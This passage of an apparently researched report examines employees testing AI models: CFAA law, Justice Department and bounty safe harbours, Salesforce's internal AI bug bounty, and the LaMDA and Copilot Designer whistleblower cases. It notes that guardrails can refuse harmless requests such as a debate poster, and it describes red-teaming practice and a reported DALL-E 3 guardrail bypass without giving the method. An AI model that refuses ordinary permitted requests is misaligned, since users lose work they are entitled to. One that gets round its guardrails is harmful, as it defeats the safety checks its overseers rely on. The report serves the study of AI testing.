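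Opening a restricted model is riskier. If the company limits the helpful-only variant to its safety team and an engineer from another team gets in with a password she found, she has bypassed a gate that was down. According to an analysis in Lawfare, one of the opinion's footnotes supports treating a password check as a gate. The law is less clear if the company leaves the variant accessible to everyone and only sends a memo telling other teams to keep out, because the Supreme Court expressly declined to decide whether contracts and policies can count as gates.

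In August 2025 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, answered that question for current employees. *NRA Group, LLC v. Nicole Durenleau; Jamie Badaczewski* (Ambro, 2025) concerned two employees of a debt-collection firm whose policies forbade sharing logins. Durenleau, at home with COVID, urgently needed a password. She gave her login to Badaczewski, who signed in as her and later e-mailed her a spreadsheet of passwords. The court held that without "evidence of code-based hacking" an employer cannot use the CFAA against current employees for breaking workplace computer policies. On that reasoning the engineer who ignores the memo is safe, but the ruling binds only federal courts in the Third Circuit, which includes Pennsylvania and New Jersey. It might not have helped Schwartz either, because he had cracked Ron B.'s password, whereas Badaczewski used a colleague's login at her request.

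### What prosecutors have promised researchers

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research. Its *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* policy defines this as accessing a computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith. Researchers must work in a way designed to avoid harm and use what they learn primarily to make such systems, or their users, safer. The department warned in its announcement that calling something research is not "a free pass", citing the example of someone who finds flaws to extort the owner.

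The policy covers employees as well as outsiders, since its definition doesn't depend on who employs the researcher. Employees may still have a harder time with it, because prosecutors must also weigh, among other factors, whether the case involves "abuse of a position of trust", which is easier to allege against someone on the payroll. The policy doesn't mention AI, and its definition is limited to security. That clearly includes a trick that makes a model leak customer records, but it may not include a test of whether the model gives worse advice to women. An employee who runs that test on a model she is allowed to use has little to fear from the CFAA anyway.

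The same policy limits charges for exceeding authorised access. Prosecutors must show that code or configuration divides the computer into areas, and that the defendant knowingly entered one that was off limits. They may rely on an employer's written policy only if it bars the person from an area in all circumstances. A memo telling other teams never to open the restricted variant might count if the variant sits in a separate area, but a rule against jailbreaking a model those teams are allowed to use would not. Prosecutors can still charge someone who is allowed to use only his own account on a shared computer but opens somebody else's, which is close to what Schwartz did.

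Schwartz probably would not have qualified as a good-faith researcher under the Justice Department's policy, because he wanted to restore his reputation as well as improve security, and he had not yet used his findings to protect anyone. The policy would not have covered his case anyway, since it guides only federal prosecutors and Oregon prosecuted him. It also does not stop a company from suing under the CFAA, and the department says that defendants cannot rely on it to claim any right.

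### Safe harbours for AI research

Some researchers want AI companies to offer safe harbours, which are promises not to punish or sue people whose testing stays within stated conditions. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues, in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, called on developers to accept reports of flaws from outsiders and to offer legal safe harbours to those who follow the rules. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, published a standard AI safe harbour. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research on their systems as authorised and not to take legal action over it.

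A promise like this can do more for a tester than the Justice Department's policy, because it gives permission before the test. But it binds only the company that makes it, and both proposals are meant for outside researchers. A promise not to sue them doesn't settle what an employee could face under her contract or confidentiality agreement, or from her manager. She needs equivalent terms in her employer's testing policy.

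She also needs them to cover her job, because an employer can dismiss someone for conduct that is not a crime. In the Oregon lottery case, Balmer noted that misusing a work computer may still lead to discipline. The debt-collection firm fired Badaczewski the day after an internal investigation identified her as the user of Durenleau's login. Both women say that executives sexually harassed them and retaliated when they resisted, and those claims were still pending when the appeals court ruled. Ambro also pointed out that employers can sue on other grounds, such as breach of contract and negligence. Whistleblower laws protect some employees who report wrongdoing, but an engineer could still lose her job over a legal jailbreak.

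## Salesforce's internal bug bounty for an AI coding tool

A testing policy can protect employees who report flaws, and some employers also reward them through an internal bug bounty. In 2024 Salesforce, which sells sales and customer service software, ran one on Agentforce for Developers, an AI tool that helps programmers write code for Salesforce's platform. A bounty gives staff advance permission to test and a reason to report what they find. Randal Schwartz had neither when he tested Intel's passwords. A bounty can also tempt staff to hoard flaws, exaggerate them or even create them.

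### One prize for the best submission

*Ethical hacking practices prove successful in ensuring trusted AI products* (Cha, Lugo and Tan, 2024) describes the bug bounty from the organisers' side. Employees reported suspected weaknesses, and the organisers scored the reports on a rubric that prioritised bias, safety and privacy. The highest-scoring submission won a cash prize, given in the announcement only as "thousands". The organisers mention no limit on which employees could enter, though they counted on the expertise of the company's developers. They did not publish the number of entries or the weight of each part of the rubric.

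Some participants found that the tool might prioritize attributes such as gender when asked for code to predict what customers would buy. Biased code has a wider effect than a biased answer in one chat because it keeps scoring every customer until somebody rewrites it. Orlando Lugo, the product manager for responsible AI, warned that such code could lead to unfair decisions in customers' applications.

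This can happen without a jailbreak. Salesforce's *AI Red Teaming* calls such cases "benign misuse" and gives a similar example, in which a marketer asks for a list of people likely to buy trainers and the model picks them by age or gender rather than past purchases. A colleague who writes this kind of code every week is more likely to notice the problem than a security team looking for attacks.

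Raaghavv Devgon, a product vulnerability engineer, won the prize. Cha and colleagues do not describe his submission, so it is unclear whether he found the gender problem.

After the bounty, Salesforce's responsible-AI team ran its own tests of the tool because the submissions had barely covered some risks. The team wrote adversarial prompts by hand covering six broad areas, which were truthfulness, robustness, safety, fairness, privacy and ethics. It then worked with the product team and AI researchers to narrow these to problems that mattered for a coding tool, such as toxic output, leaks of sensitive content and bias against protected groups. The team wrote a second set of prompts for those problems, and Salesforce used the results to build new guardrails. Salesforce also hired an outside vendor to attack the tool.

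### The 90% reduction

Salesforce reports that the new guardrails cut problematic outputs from adversarial prompts by 90%. This reduction can't be attributed to the bounty, because specialists ran at least two rounds of testing between the employees' reports and the final figure. The employees' reports may have shown the specialists where to look, or the specialists might have found the same problems without them.

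The 90% reduction is also hard to interpret because Cha and colleagues give no starting rate. A fall from 500 bad outputs per 1,000 prompts to 50 is a 90% reduction, and so is a fall from 20 to 2. If the team measured the improvement on the same prompts it had used to design the guardrails, the result is weak evidence of how the guardrails would handle prompts the team had not thought of. A guardrail can reach 90% by refusing many harmless requests, which would make the tool worse for programmers.

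Salesforce's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) gives a more informative figure for another project. Working with a partner firm, Salesforce reduced biased outputs in generated content from 69% to 4%. That is a slightly larger relative fall, and the two rates show that the problem was severe at the start and that one output in 25 was still biased at the end. Testing before launch cut toxic, biased or unsafe outputs from an AI marketing feature by only 35%.

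The responsible-AI team could have measured the bounty itself without much difficulty. It could have listed the flaws it suspected before opening the employees' submissions, then counted the confirmed flaws that appeared only in the submissions. Dividing the cost of the prize and the checking by that number would give another company a rough estimate of the cost per additional flaw found.

### What Salesforce has reported since

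Salesforce has kept using its staff as testers, in several formats. *Red Teaming xGen Text-Generation Model for Safety* describes a hackathon in which more than 100 employees tested xGen, the company's family of language models. They could edit the model's system prompt, write in any language and stay anonymous. Most of the unconventional attacks came from people who chose anonymity. That suggests some employees hold back their stranger ideas when their names are attached, even when the company has asked them to attack the model. However, the people who chose anonymity might have been just as bold under their own names.

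Salesforce's *Diverse and Ethical Product Testing* (December 2024) describes "trust testing" of the company's Agentforce agents. Employees from different countries and backgrounds invented characters, such as a teacher who switches between English and Hindi, and talked to the agents in character. They found that the agents responded inconsistently to different dialects of English and to what people disclosed about their identity.

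Software now does much of the repetitive work of probing models. Salesforce's *Automating the Adversary* describes an internal tool called fuzzai, which rewords a known attack in many ways, sends the variants to a model and has another model judge the replies. Salesforce used fuzzai on Agentforce for Developers and other products, and the tool contributed to nearly 60 findings across eight technologies. It also reduces how much harmful material staff must read or view, a burden that a cash prize does not remove.

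According to Salesforce's *Trusted AI and Agents Impact Report* (2025), the company files ethical risks in the same system as software bugs. Each risk has an owner, a severity score and a deadline, and an unresolved risk can delay a launch. This tracking is probably more useful than the prize, since an employee who reports biased code can expect somebody to be responsible for fixing it.

Salesforce's *How we build trusted AI*, a page from 2026, still lists hackathons and bug bounties among the company's methods. *Trust in the Era of Agents*, which presents the highlights of Salesforce's second annual report, mentions more than 240 reviews of customer-facing AI features but gives no results from employee bounties.

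### Bounties at Dynatrace and Pluralsight

Two other technology companies have described internal bounties for ordinary security flaws. Dynatrace, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, launched its scheme from its office in Linz, Austria. Pluralsight, an online training company, created its own as part of a security awareness programme.

| | Salesforce | Dynatrace | Pluralsight |
|---|---|---|---|
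| Who could take part | Employees, with developers most in mind | Research and development staff | All employees who receive benefits |
| What counted | Bias, safety and privacy flaws in one AI tool | Security bugs in the company's products | Any new security or privacy problem |
| Reward | One cash prize | Up to $1,000 for each valid bug | A collectable coin |
| Reported result | Flaws such as gender bias in code | Nearly twice as many bugs as expected | Over 100 coins awarded |

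Dynatrace based its rewards on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an industry standard that rates a security flaw from 0 to 10. It multiplied the score by 25 for a low-severity bug, 50 for a medium one, 75 for a high one and 100 for a critical one. Employees could work out what a bug was worth, and they still earned a reward for a second or third bug. The reward pool ran out, and the company had to double it.

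Pluralsight's coins cost about $5 each to make and carried puzzles that led to a secret website. Anyone who earned the four ordinary coins and solved the puzzles could get a fifth. The first report came after three days and was about backups of fairly sensitive data that the company no longer needed. Later reports covered an office door that didn't close properly and access rights that people had kept after changing jobs, the same kind of leftover access that had let Schwartz back into his old division at Intel.

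Salesforce's design seems the weakest of the three for collecting many reports, because an employee with a modest finding had little chance of winning and was promised nothing else. It may be better for encouraging one careful piece of work. Pluralsight's open entry is attractive for AI tools because noticing a biased or false answer often takes knowledge of sales, law or another language more than programming skill. At the xGen hackathon, a communications lead and a policy manager were among those who won prizes for the most interesting attack.

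### Staff who are paid twice

Finding vulnerabilities in products sounds close to what Devgon's employer already paid him to do. A company that gives such people bounties may pay extra for work it would have got anyway, and it may encourage them to save their best findings for the competition. But Rethink Priorities' *AI Safety Bounties* notes that salaried testers may go easy on their employer's product or their colleagues' work. A bounty gives them some reason to test more rigorously.

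The simplest remedy is to bar people from claiming bounties for systems they are assigned to test. In the running example, the reporting engineer could claim for the novel-scene trick, but the tester could not. But the company then loses its most skilled entrants and has to settle disputes about what each person's job covers. It could instead let testers enter for recognition only. Pluralsight largely avoids the problem by giving everyone a $5 coin, although a coin may not persuade someone to spend a weekend on a difficult attack.

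### Planted and hoarded flaws

A developer who earns money for finding bugs can write one and then report it. Pluralsight worried about this and allowed each person one coin per quarter and one per category, so there was little to gain from planting bugs repeatedly. Where the rewards are larger, a company can check the version history and refuse to pay anyone for bugs in code they wrote or approved. This rule excludes the people who know the code best, and it fails if the developer tells a friend where to look.

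Version history is less helpful with AI, because a flaw in a model's behaviour usually has no single author. An employee could introduce a flaw by altering training data or a system prompt, but she would seldom need to, because models already have plenty of flaws to report. A more realistic worry is that employees will delay reporting the flaws they find. For example, an employee who finds a leak in March may not report it until a competition she expects in June, leaving customers exposed in the meantime.

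A permanent scheme removes most of the reason to delay reporting a flaw. Pluralsight tells staff to report at once even if they have already received that quarter's coin, and gives them an IOU. Such a scheme needs an open-ended budget and someone to read reports all year. A company that wants an occasional competition could let people enter flaws they have already reported, as long as they met the normal deadline. This would also fit the one-day limit in the model clause, which a prize for undisclosed flaws would undermine.

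### Insiders with an unfair advantage

Some employees can read the source code, the system prompt or the list of known problems, while others have only the chat window. A company wants its insiders to use what they know. Dynatrace saw an advantage in its staff needing no time to learn the product. But in a contest for one prize, employees who have only the chat window may decide not to take part.

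Dynatrace had a subtler version of this problem. Employees with a strong security background could argue more convincingly for a bug's worst possible consequences, and so for a higher reward. The payment formula gave them a reason to argue over even a tenth of a point, since a score of 6.9 paid $345 and a score of 7.0 paid $525. The product team has reason to argue for a lower score if a high one can delay its launch, as it can at Salesforce.

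To fix this, someone outside both groups should write the severity assessment, using the reporter's evidence and ignoring the rhetoric. Anyone who helped write the rubric should not compete. A company can also give all entrants the same background documents, or offer separate prizes to specialists and everyone else. Independent assessment takes more of the judges' time, and giving every entrant a system prompt spreads information that an attacker would want.

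### The cost of checking reports

Dynatrace found that validating reports took a lot of time that its security staff would otherwise have spent testing. Hammond (2022), in *Considerations for running an internal bug bounty program*, lists more difficulties: reports vary in quality, several people describe the same bug in different words, checkers sometimes can't reproduce it, and employees lose interest if replies or payments are slow. Hammond concludes that a company should almost always use a dedicated platform such as Intigriti, which published the advice and sells that service. The difficulties are believable, because Dynatrace reported some of them independently, but the conclusion deserves more caution. Dynatrace collected reports through its own confidential internal channel, and Pluralsight took them by email, by Slack message or in person.

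Salesforce has since automated part of the checking for vulnerability reports from customers and outside researchers. *Scaling Trust*, by McCracken and 2024 bounty winner Devgon, describes an AI agent that makes a first assessment and recommends a reply, while engineers keep the final decision. The agent's first assessment is right more than 90% of the time, but it makes enough errors that an engineer still has to check it. The team handled 30% more reports in a year without hiring anyone. A web form that requires certain details also replaced free-form emails. In an employee scheme, however, the hospital clerk who saw another patient's diagnosis may give up halfway through a demanding form.

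A bounty with a narrow scope costs less. Cha and colleagues advise companies that hire outside testers to focus on one product or a few risks, because this produces more and better results than trying to break everything. But a narrow bounty will miss flaws its organisers did not think to ask about, so staff still need somewhere to report them.

### Why flaws in AI models are harder to score

An ordinary software bug usually behaves the same way each time on the same version of the program, so a checker can follow the reported steps and see whether, for example, a password file appears. A language model normally picks each word with some randomness, so the same prompt may produce biased code on one attempt and acceptable code on the next.

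This makes it easy to reject an honest report. Suppose the coding tool uses gender in 30% of its answers to a prompt. A checker who tries the prompt five times has about a one in six chance of never seeing the problem. If it appears in only 5% of answers, even 20 attempts will miss it more than a third of the time, yet a tool with thousands of users would produce code with the problem every day. A report can also overstate a problem, as when an entrant runs a prompt 200 times and submits the single bad reply.

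A report should therefore give the exact prompt, the model version, the settings, and the number of attempts and failures. The checkers can then repeat the test often enough to confirm the failure rate. This takes computing time, and somebody has to read the outputs or trust another model to judge them. The xGen hackathon let entrants mark their own attacks as successful for its live leaderboard. Self-marking kept the event moving but would be a poor basis for paying people.

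Judges who agree on the rate of a flaw may still disagree on its severity, because almost identical code could do different kinds of harm. A shop that uses gender to choose which shoes to advertise may annoy its customers, while a lender that uses it to decide who gets a loan may break the law. One judge might score the flaw by its most likely use and another by its worst. Salesforce acknowledged a related limit in its 2025 transparency report, which says that a toxicity score can't show how often a model will produce toxic content or how severe that content will be.

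CVSS is of little use here because it was designed for attacks on computer systems and doesn't measure unfairness. Two judges could instead work independently, giving each flaw separate scores for frequency, harm and the effort needed to trigger it, with a third judge settling large differences. This takes more time than having one judge use a rubric, but employees can see why their submissions lost.

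Deciding what counts as one flaw is also hard. If the novel-scene trick also works for a play and a film script, the engineer could submit one report or three. OpenAI had this problem in its 2022 ChatGPT Feedback Contest, where a panel awarded 20 prizes of $500 in credits to the best of about 1,500 entries. According to Rethink Priorities, one researcher thought none of the entries had taught OpenAI's researchers anything valuable, and blamed mistakes in the contest's design. In future, that researcher would ask each entrant for a set of examples that point to one underlying problem.

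### How public AI bounties decide what to pay for

Public bounties handle these disputes mostly by paying for fewer kinds of flaw. Microsoft's AI bounty pays only for reproducible flaws that rate as critical or important on the company's own scale, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft is paying out some huge rewards for spotting AI security issues* (2025). OpenAI (2026) opened a public safety bounty in March for problems that carry a real risk of harm but don't qualify as security flaws. It pays up to $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible issues, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

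OpenAI's biology bounty comes closest to a simple test. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required one prompt that would get the model to answer all five set questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. The first person to succeed would receive $25,000, and OpenAI could give smaller awards for partial success. In July OpenAI made the programme permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000. These rules leave little room for dispute about who has succeeded, but the gender finding would not have qualified for a reward under them.

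Google pays according to the type of harm. Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* lists up to $20,000 for making a flagship product take unauthorised actions, $15,000 for extracting sensitive data and up to $5,000 for lesser problems such as phishing help, before bonuses. Google's earlier rules (2023) excluded harmful answers that were already available online. A company that applied the same exclusion to its staff might reject the engineer's report because instructions for stealing passwords are easy to find, even though her trick could also work on more dangerous requests.

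It is unclear whether these schemes are open to the developers' own employees. Anthropic (2025) invited experienced red teamers to apply for its jailbreak bounty and did not mention staff in the announcement. It kept the programme invitation-only so that it could respond to submissions promptly, but this restriction would also let it turn employees away without a written rule.

Public bug bounties can pay much more than internal ones. Salesforce has paid outside hackers as much as $60,000 for a single report, against a staff prize in the "thousands". An employee who knows of a serious flaw could pass it to a friend outside the company and share the money. A company with both kinds of bounty should tell staff in writing that they may not claim from the public one, directly or through someone else. It could also raise the internal reward to match, but it would then be paying outsiders' rates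 to people who already draw a salary.

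## Google's LaMDA and Microsoft's Copilot Designer: testing beyond the assignment

Employees who enter a bug bounty know beforehand what they may test and who will read the results. Blake Lemoine at Google and Shane Jones at Microsoft made their best-known findings without such an arrangement. Lemoine asked questions outside his assignment, while Jones tested a Microsoft product in his own time without being assigned to. Both eventually took their concerns to politicians and the press. Google dismissed Lemoine in 2022, while Jones was still signing letters as a Microsoft engineering lead in March 2024.

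### From bias tests to questions about a soul

LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications) was a chatbot system that Google had not yet released when Lemoine, who worked in the company's Responsible AI organisation, tested it. He later told Futurism that in 2021 a safety team was checking whether LaMDA was fit for use in products. The team was concerned about bias but had nobody to test for it. A vice president asked Lemoine's manager for help, and the testing became part of Lemoine's job for one quarter. He gave his findings to the team building LaMDA so that it could retrain the model.

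Lemoine described two of his tests in Mind Matters News' *A Chat with Blake Lemoine on Google and AI Sentience* (2023). In one, he had LaMDA continue a story about a man applying for a bank loan, and used the result as a control. He then described the man as young or old, or as white, Chinese or African, and checked whether the story changed. In the other, he asked LaMDA to play a religious official in different places and name its religion, to see whether the answers would match the faiths people hold there or the heavily Christian text of the internet. For Israel, where he thought any single answer would show bias, LaMDA's answer was the Jedi Order.

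Lemoine also kept up conversations about religion "for my own personal edification", as he put it in Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022). In one, LaMDA's reply was that it had a soul. In March 2022 he and a colleague held nine conversations with LaMDA through a chat page inside Google. He edited them into a single interview in *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022), under the heading "Privileged & Confidential, Need to Know".

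Google's top executives received the interview in April, according to CNN (2022). Live Science reports that the pair emailed 200 employees about LaMDA's supposed sentience. By then Lemoine had long been in a dispute with managers and human resources. Deccan Herald reported that he wanted Google to seek LaMDA's consent before experimenting on it. A team that included ethicists and technologists reviewed his concerns, and Google told him the evidence did not support them.

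### Why Google dismissed Lemoine

On 5 June 2022 Lemoine gave a US senator's office documents that he claimed showed religious discrimination by Google and its technology. The next day Google put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality policy. He published the interview the following weekend, when the Washington Post ran a profile of him. Some reports, including NPR's, wrongly put the publication before the leave. It could have contributed to his dismissal in July, but not to the leave.

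According to Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'*, Google's other stated reasons for the leave included Lemoine's attempt to hire a lawyer for the chatbot and his conversations with members of the House Judiciary Committee about Google's allegedly unethical conduct. Lemoine disputed the first, saying that he only introduced the chatbot to a lawyer and that the chatbot then did the hiring (Lodewick, 2022, *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record*).

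When Google confirmed Lemoine's dismissal, it called his claims about LaMDA "wholly unfounded" and accused him of persistently violating its employment and data security policies, including the requirement to safeguard product information. None of its stated reasons concerned the questions he had asked LaMDA. Hundreds of Google's researchers and engineers had also talked to the system, so having an unusual conversation with it was hardly an offence. In the terms used for the four employees, Lemoine's dispute with Google was about permission to tell others about LaMDA.

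Lemoine did not deny sharing the interview. He agreed that he had written it for internal use, but argued that creating intelligent entities was "no longer a private decision". In a Twitter post quoted by Dazed, he described what he had shared as "a discussion that I had with one of my coworkers". He also said that a vice president at the company had laughed at him and that human resources had asked if he had seen a psychiatrist recently.

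### What the LaMDA interview could show

Lemoine and his colleague documented their work well enough that a sceptical coworker could have checked almost all of it. They recorded when the conversations took place and which LaMDA persona they had used, named someone who could identify the underlying model, marked the prompts they had edited, and linked to the full transcripts.

Leading questions weakened Lemoine's interview with LaMDA. Near the start, he told LaMDA he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked if that was true. Later he told it that the purpose of the conversation was to convince more engineers that it was a person. A model trained on human dialogue is likely to give answers that fit such premises. Unlike Lemoine's loan test, the interview had no control. He could have asked the same questions while assuming that LaMDA was not sentient, to see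 whether the answers reversed. Robert Marks, who interviewed Lemoine for Mind Matters News, had asked OpenAI's GPT-3 twice whether it was sentient and got a yes and a no. Even a consistent answer from LaMDA would have proved little, since training can produce a consistent but false claim.

Some of the answers were also hard to take literally. LaMDA said that it enjoyed spending time with friends and family, and that it sat quietly every day to meditate. Lemoine later explained that it regarded its developers as friends and family, but he based this on another of its answers. AI researchers almost unanimously rejected his conclusion that LaMDA was sentient. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the field, called it "nonsense on stilts" and pointed out that such models only predict patterns in text that people have written.

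The document was more cautious than the headlines. It conceded that it could not settle whether LaMDA was sentient, and asked Google to help develop a framework for such questions. That request was reasonable, even though the interview was poor evidence of sentience.

Lemoine's assigned work received far less attention. Prater (2022) reported in *Google's AI chatbot* that Lemoine also called LaMDA racist and biased after his dismissal. Lemoine told Futurism that he had warned Google about LaMDA's tendency to psychoanalyse users, which could be dangerous for people in distress. He also said his safety concerns were partly why Google dropped a release planned for autumn 2022. If he is right, his testing was more useful to Google than the dispute over sentience suggests.

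### Jones tests a product that was already public

Copilot Designer was Microsoft's tool for generating images from written prompts, using OpenAI's DALL-E 3. It was already public when Jones tested it, so customers could enter the same prompts and get similar results. His case is therefore mainly about what an employee may say in public about his employer's product and whether the company has to listen to him, rather than about secret access.

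The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024) reports that Jones tested Copilot Designer in his spare time and had no part in developing it. He began in November 2023, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). Jones called the testing "my own personal red teaming work", but Windows Central's *Demons, Darth Vader mutilating babies, and sexualized women next to car crashes* calls him a red teamer for Copilot, which makes the testing sound like part of his job.

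Jones (2024) describes what followed in *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, a letter to Microsoft's board with earlier letters attached. By his account, he found a flaw at the beginning of December that let him bypass some of DALL-E 3's guardrails against harmful images. He reported it to Microsoft, which told him to report it to OpenAI himself. He did so through OpenAI's website on 9 December and received no reply.

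On 14 December Jones posted an open letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to suspend DALL-E 3. He described the violent images the flaw made possible, but not how to exploit it, and stated that the views were his own. Then he told his managers about the post. His own manager soon told him that Microsoft's legal department demanded he delete it immediately and would email him its reasons. Jones deleted it. He says he asked for the reasons repeatedly over the next month and never received them.

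On 30 January 2024, days after fake explicit images of Taylor Swift spread online, Jones wrote to two senators, a congressman and Washington State's attorney general. He later met staff of the Senate Commerce Committee. On 14 February he tried again inside Microsoft, with a post urging senior leaders to withdraw Copilot Designer temporarily.

On 6 March he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, and to a committee of Microsoft's board. He gave the committee a link to more than 200 troubling images from Copilot Designer. He asked the committee to order independent investigations of the LinkedIn takedown and of the decision to keep marketing the product without disclosing its risks. He also asked for a review of how Microsoft handled reports about AI. He told the FTC that Microsoft had refused to withdraw the tool, and had then failed to add warnings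 or change its Android rating from "E for Everyone" to a mature one.

Microsoft maintained that Jones should use its internal channels. In January it told GeekWire that it had recommended them so that it could test his concerns "before escalating it publicly". It also said that it had investigated his report and found that his techniques did not bypass the safety filters in any of its image products. OpenAI had also investigated and reached the same conclusion about its own systems. *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024) reported that in March Microsoft thanked Jones for testing its technology and again pointed to the internal channels. The FTC confirmed receiving his letter but did not comment further.

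### A disputed flaw and a reproducible one

The first of Jones's two findings was the technique for getting around the guardrails. Both companies deny that it worked, while Jones maintains that it did. He did not describe it in his public letters, so their readers cannot tell who is right.

His second finding was that Copilot Designer sometimes added harmful content to ordinary requests. The prompt "car accident" produced images including one of a woman in underwear kneeling in front of the car. The evidence for this finding is much better than for his first. CNBC reproduced almost all of the scenarios he described on the standard version of the tool, according to Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter*. OpenAI had disclosed in October 2023 that an early version of DALL-E 3 could produce suggestive images, particularly of women, from innocent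 prompts.

Microsoft's statement about bypasses does not address this finding, because a customer who types "car accident" is not trying to bypass anything. The finding is an example of what Salesforce calls benign misuse.

The archive of 200 images does not give the failure rate that a bounty's judges would want, because Jones did not state in his letters how many attempts he made. He wrote that the sexualised images appeared in "some of the pictures". His categories also varied in seriousness. A filter is more clearly needed for pictures of teenagers with assault rifles than for the misuse of trademarks, which he also listed.

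### What Microsoft changed

By 8 March, two days after the letters to the FTC and the board, Copilot Designer was blocking the prompts "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", a reference to cannabis. It also refused to draw teenagers or children playing assassins with assault rifles. Microsoft did not credit Jones. It said in a statement quoted by Neowin that it was continuously monitoring the system and "putting additional controls in place".

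These fixes were narrow. Blocking "pro choice" prevents the images of demons and mutilated infants that the phrase had produced, but it also prevents a student from using the phrase to make a debate poster. According to The Decoder, Copilot Designer still generated images of violent car crashes and Disney characters.

Microsoft also added a warning that could discourage other employees from voluntarily testing the tool. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images* quotes a message telling users that further violations "may lead to automatic suspension of your access". Users are invited to report mistakes, which helps a customer with a harmless request. But an employee who repeats a prompt that breaks the rules to measure how often the tool fails could lose access, unless Microsoft exempts her account.

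### A report that no team owned

Microsoft was right that it had internal channels. Jones had used several of them, and by his account this is how they responded:

| Where Jones took his concerns | What happened |
|---|---|
| Report It Now, the security incident system | Closed the case the same day and suggested OpenAI's website |
| Office of Responsible AI | Took reports at an email address that reached five people and gave no tracking numbers |
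| Managers of Copilot Designer | Met him, but did not withdraw the product or add suitable warnings |
| Internal post to senior leaders | Drew more than 70,000 views |

The security team explained that it watched for threats to Microsoft's network and user accounts. That was a reasonable reply, since disturbing images threaten neither, but the team then closed the case and left Jones to find out who was responsible. A senior leader for Copilot Designer told him that the product team did not receive reports sent to the Office of Responsible AI, which seems the natural place to send them.

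Sending Jones to OpenAI did not solve the problem either, because the companies shared responsibility for the images: OpenAI's model generated them, and Microsoft decided which ones reached its customers. Jones told O'Brien that the main problem was in DALL-E, but that people using it through ChatGPT would not get the same harmful images because OpenAI had added different safeguards. OpenAI could therefore test its own product, correctly find nothing wrong and close the report while Copilot Designer remained unchanged. The hospital clerk who saw another patient's diagnosis could face the same problem if the IT department blamed the chatbot's developer and the developer blamed the hospital's records.

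A simple rule would prevent most of this. The team that first receives a report keeps it until a named person on another team accepts it. If the problem involves a supplier, the company makes the referral, since it has the contract and knows the supplier's engineers. The rule will take up some of the first team's time with problems it cannot fix, and people will argue over who has to accept a difficult report. But a dispute between two managers is easier to settle than one between an employee and a company.

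Someone also has to tell the employee what happened to the report. Microsoft says that one of its senior product leaders passed Jones's feedback to OpenAI, which investigated right away. If so, someone was responsible for the report for a while, but on 30 January Jones said that Microsoft had still not contacted him to discuss his concerns. An employee who hears nothing cannot tell a careful investigation from neglect. A large number of reports makes this worse. Jones claimed that the Copilot team received over 1,000 complaints a day and lacked the staff to investigate them all.

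Google had a milder form of the same problem. The safety team was responsible for bias, and the builders knew what to do with Lemoine's findings on it, but no team was responsible for sentience and there was no agreed test for it. Google reviewed his sentience claim and gave him an answer, a fuller response than Jones got in December, but neither side had decided beforehand what evidence would count.

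### When the companies could have kept the matter inside

Microsoft's best chance to resolve the matter internally was on 1 December, when its security team closed the case. The team could have forwarded the report to the Copilot Designer team in one email. Microsoft had a second chance two weeks later, when Jones posted on LinkedIn. He took the post down when his manager told him to and offered to help fix the flaw, so he was evidently still willing to work with the company. A lawyer could have called him, explained the objection and arranged a meeting with the product team. Jones waited more than six weeks after removing the post before he wrote to lawmakers.

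The February post gave Microsoft a third chance to respond. It mentioned both the "pro choice" prompt and the one about teenagers with assault rifles. Microsoft had blocked both by 8 March, so the fixes were apparently not difficult, and the timing suggests that the letters and press coverage led Microsoft to prioritize them. Jones might have gone outside the company anyway, because he wanted Microsoft to withdraw the product and it was unlikely to agree. His later requests for a warning and a higher age rating were much easier to meet. If Microsoft had granted one of them, or explained why it refused, he would have had less reason to write to the FTC.

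Such a moment is harder to find at Google. The company could have agreed on an experiment with Lemoine in advance, including the control his interview lacked, and brought in an outsider to judge the result. It could also have avoided laughing at him. Google had reason to prepare a better answer, because two former leaders of its Ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, had warned people there that users might come to believe such systems were sentient. Both had left by early 2021 after disputes with the company. Even so, Lemoine believed that the public should decide what kinds of intelligent entities to create, and an internal review could not have given the public that choice.

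### What the companies could fairly object to

Google had good grounds to object to the published interview because it contained pages of output from an unreleased product, and Lemoine had put the confidentiality heading on it himself. He did not need to release the transcript to argue publicly that companies need rules for AI that might be sentient. Google's objection does not depend on his being wrong about LaMDA, although stronger evidence would have given him a better case for publishing anyway.

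Google's complaint about contact with the House Judiciary Committee is harder to defend. A company can ask staff not to give product secrets to politicians, but some laws protect staff who talk to politicians about suspected misconduct. Companies and staff can also disagree about what to share with outside safety evaluators, as OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in 2026 showed.

Microsoft had a weaker case against Jones's LinkedIn letter. It could reasonably complain that he went public only five days after writing to OpenAI, which left little time to investigate and fix a flaw. It could also dislike one of its engineers publicly urging a close partner to withdraw its model. But the letter revealed no method or trade secret. By March he was also disclosing internal information, such as what a senior leader had told him in a meeting, and Microsoft would have had a stronger confidentiality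 argument against that. The lawyers may also have had a sound reason for the December takedown, but they never explained it to Jones, so he couldn't know whether a shorter letter, or the same letter a month later, would have been acceptable.

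## Anthropic and OpenAI: staff reports as evidence about a model

Microsoft and Google treated what Jones and Lemoine told them as concerns to investigate and answer. AI developers can also use the absence of such reports. If hundreds of employees work with a new model every day and none of them reports anything sinister, the developer can offer that as evidence that the model is safe. Anthropic has made a version of this argument since 2025. When a developer relies on this argument, the silent engineer's decision matters more, because an employee who keeps an odd result to himself makes the model look safer than it is.

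### The argument from heavy use

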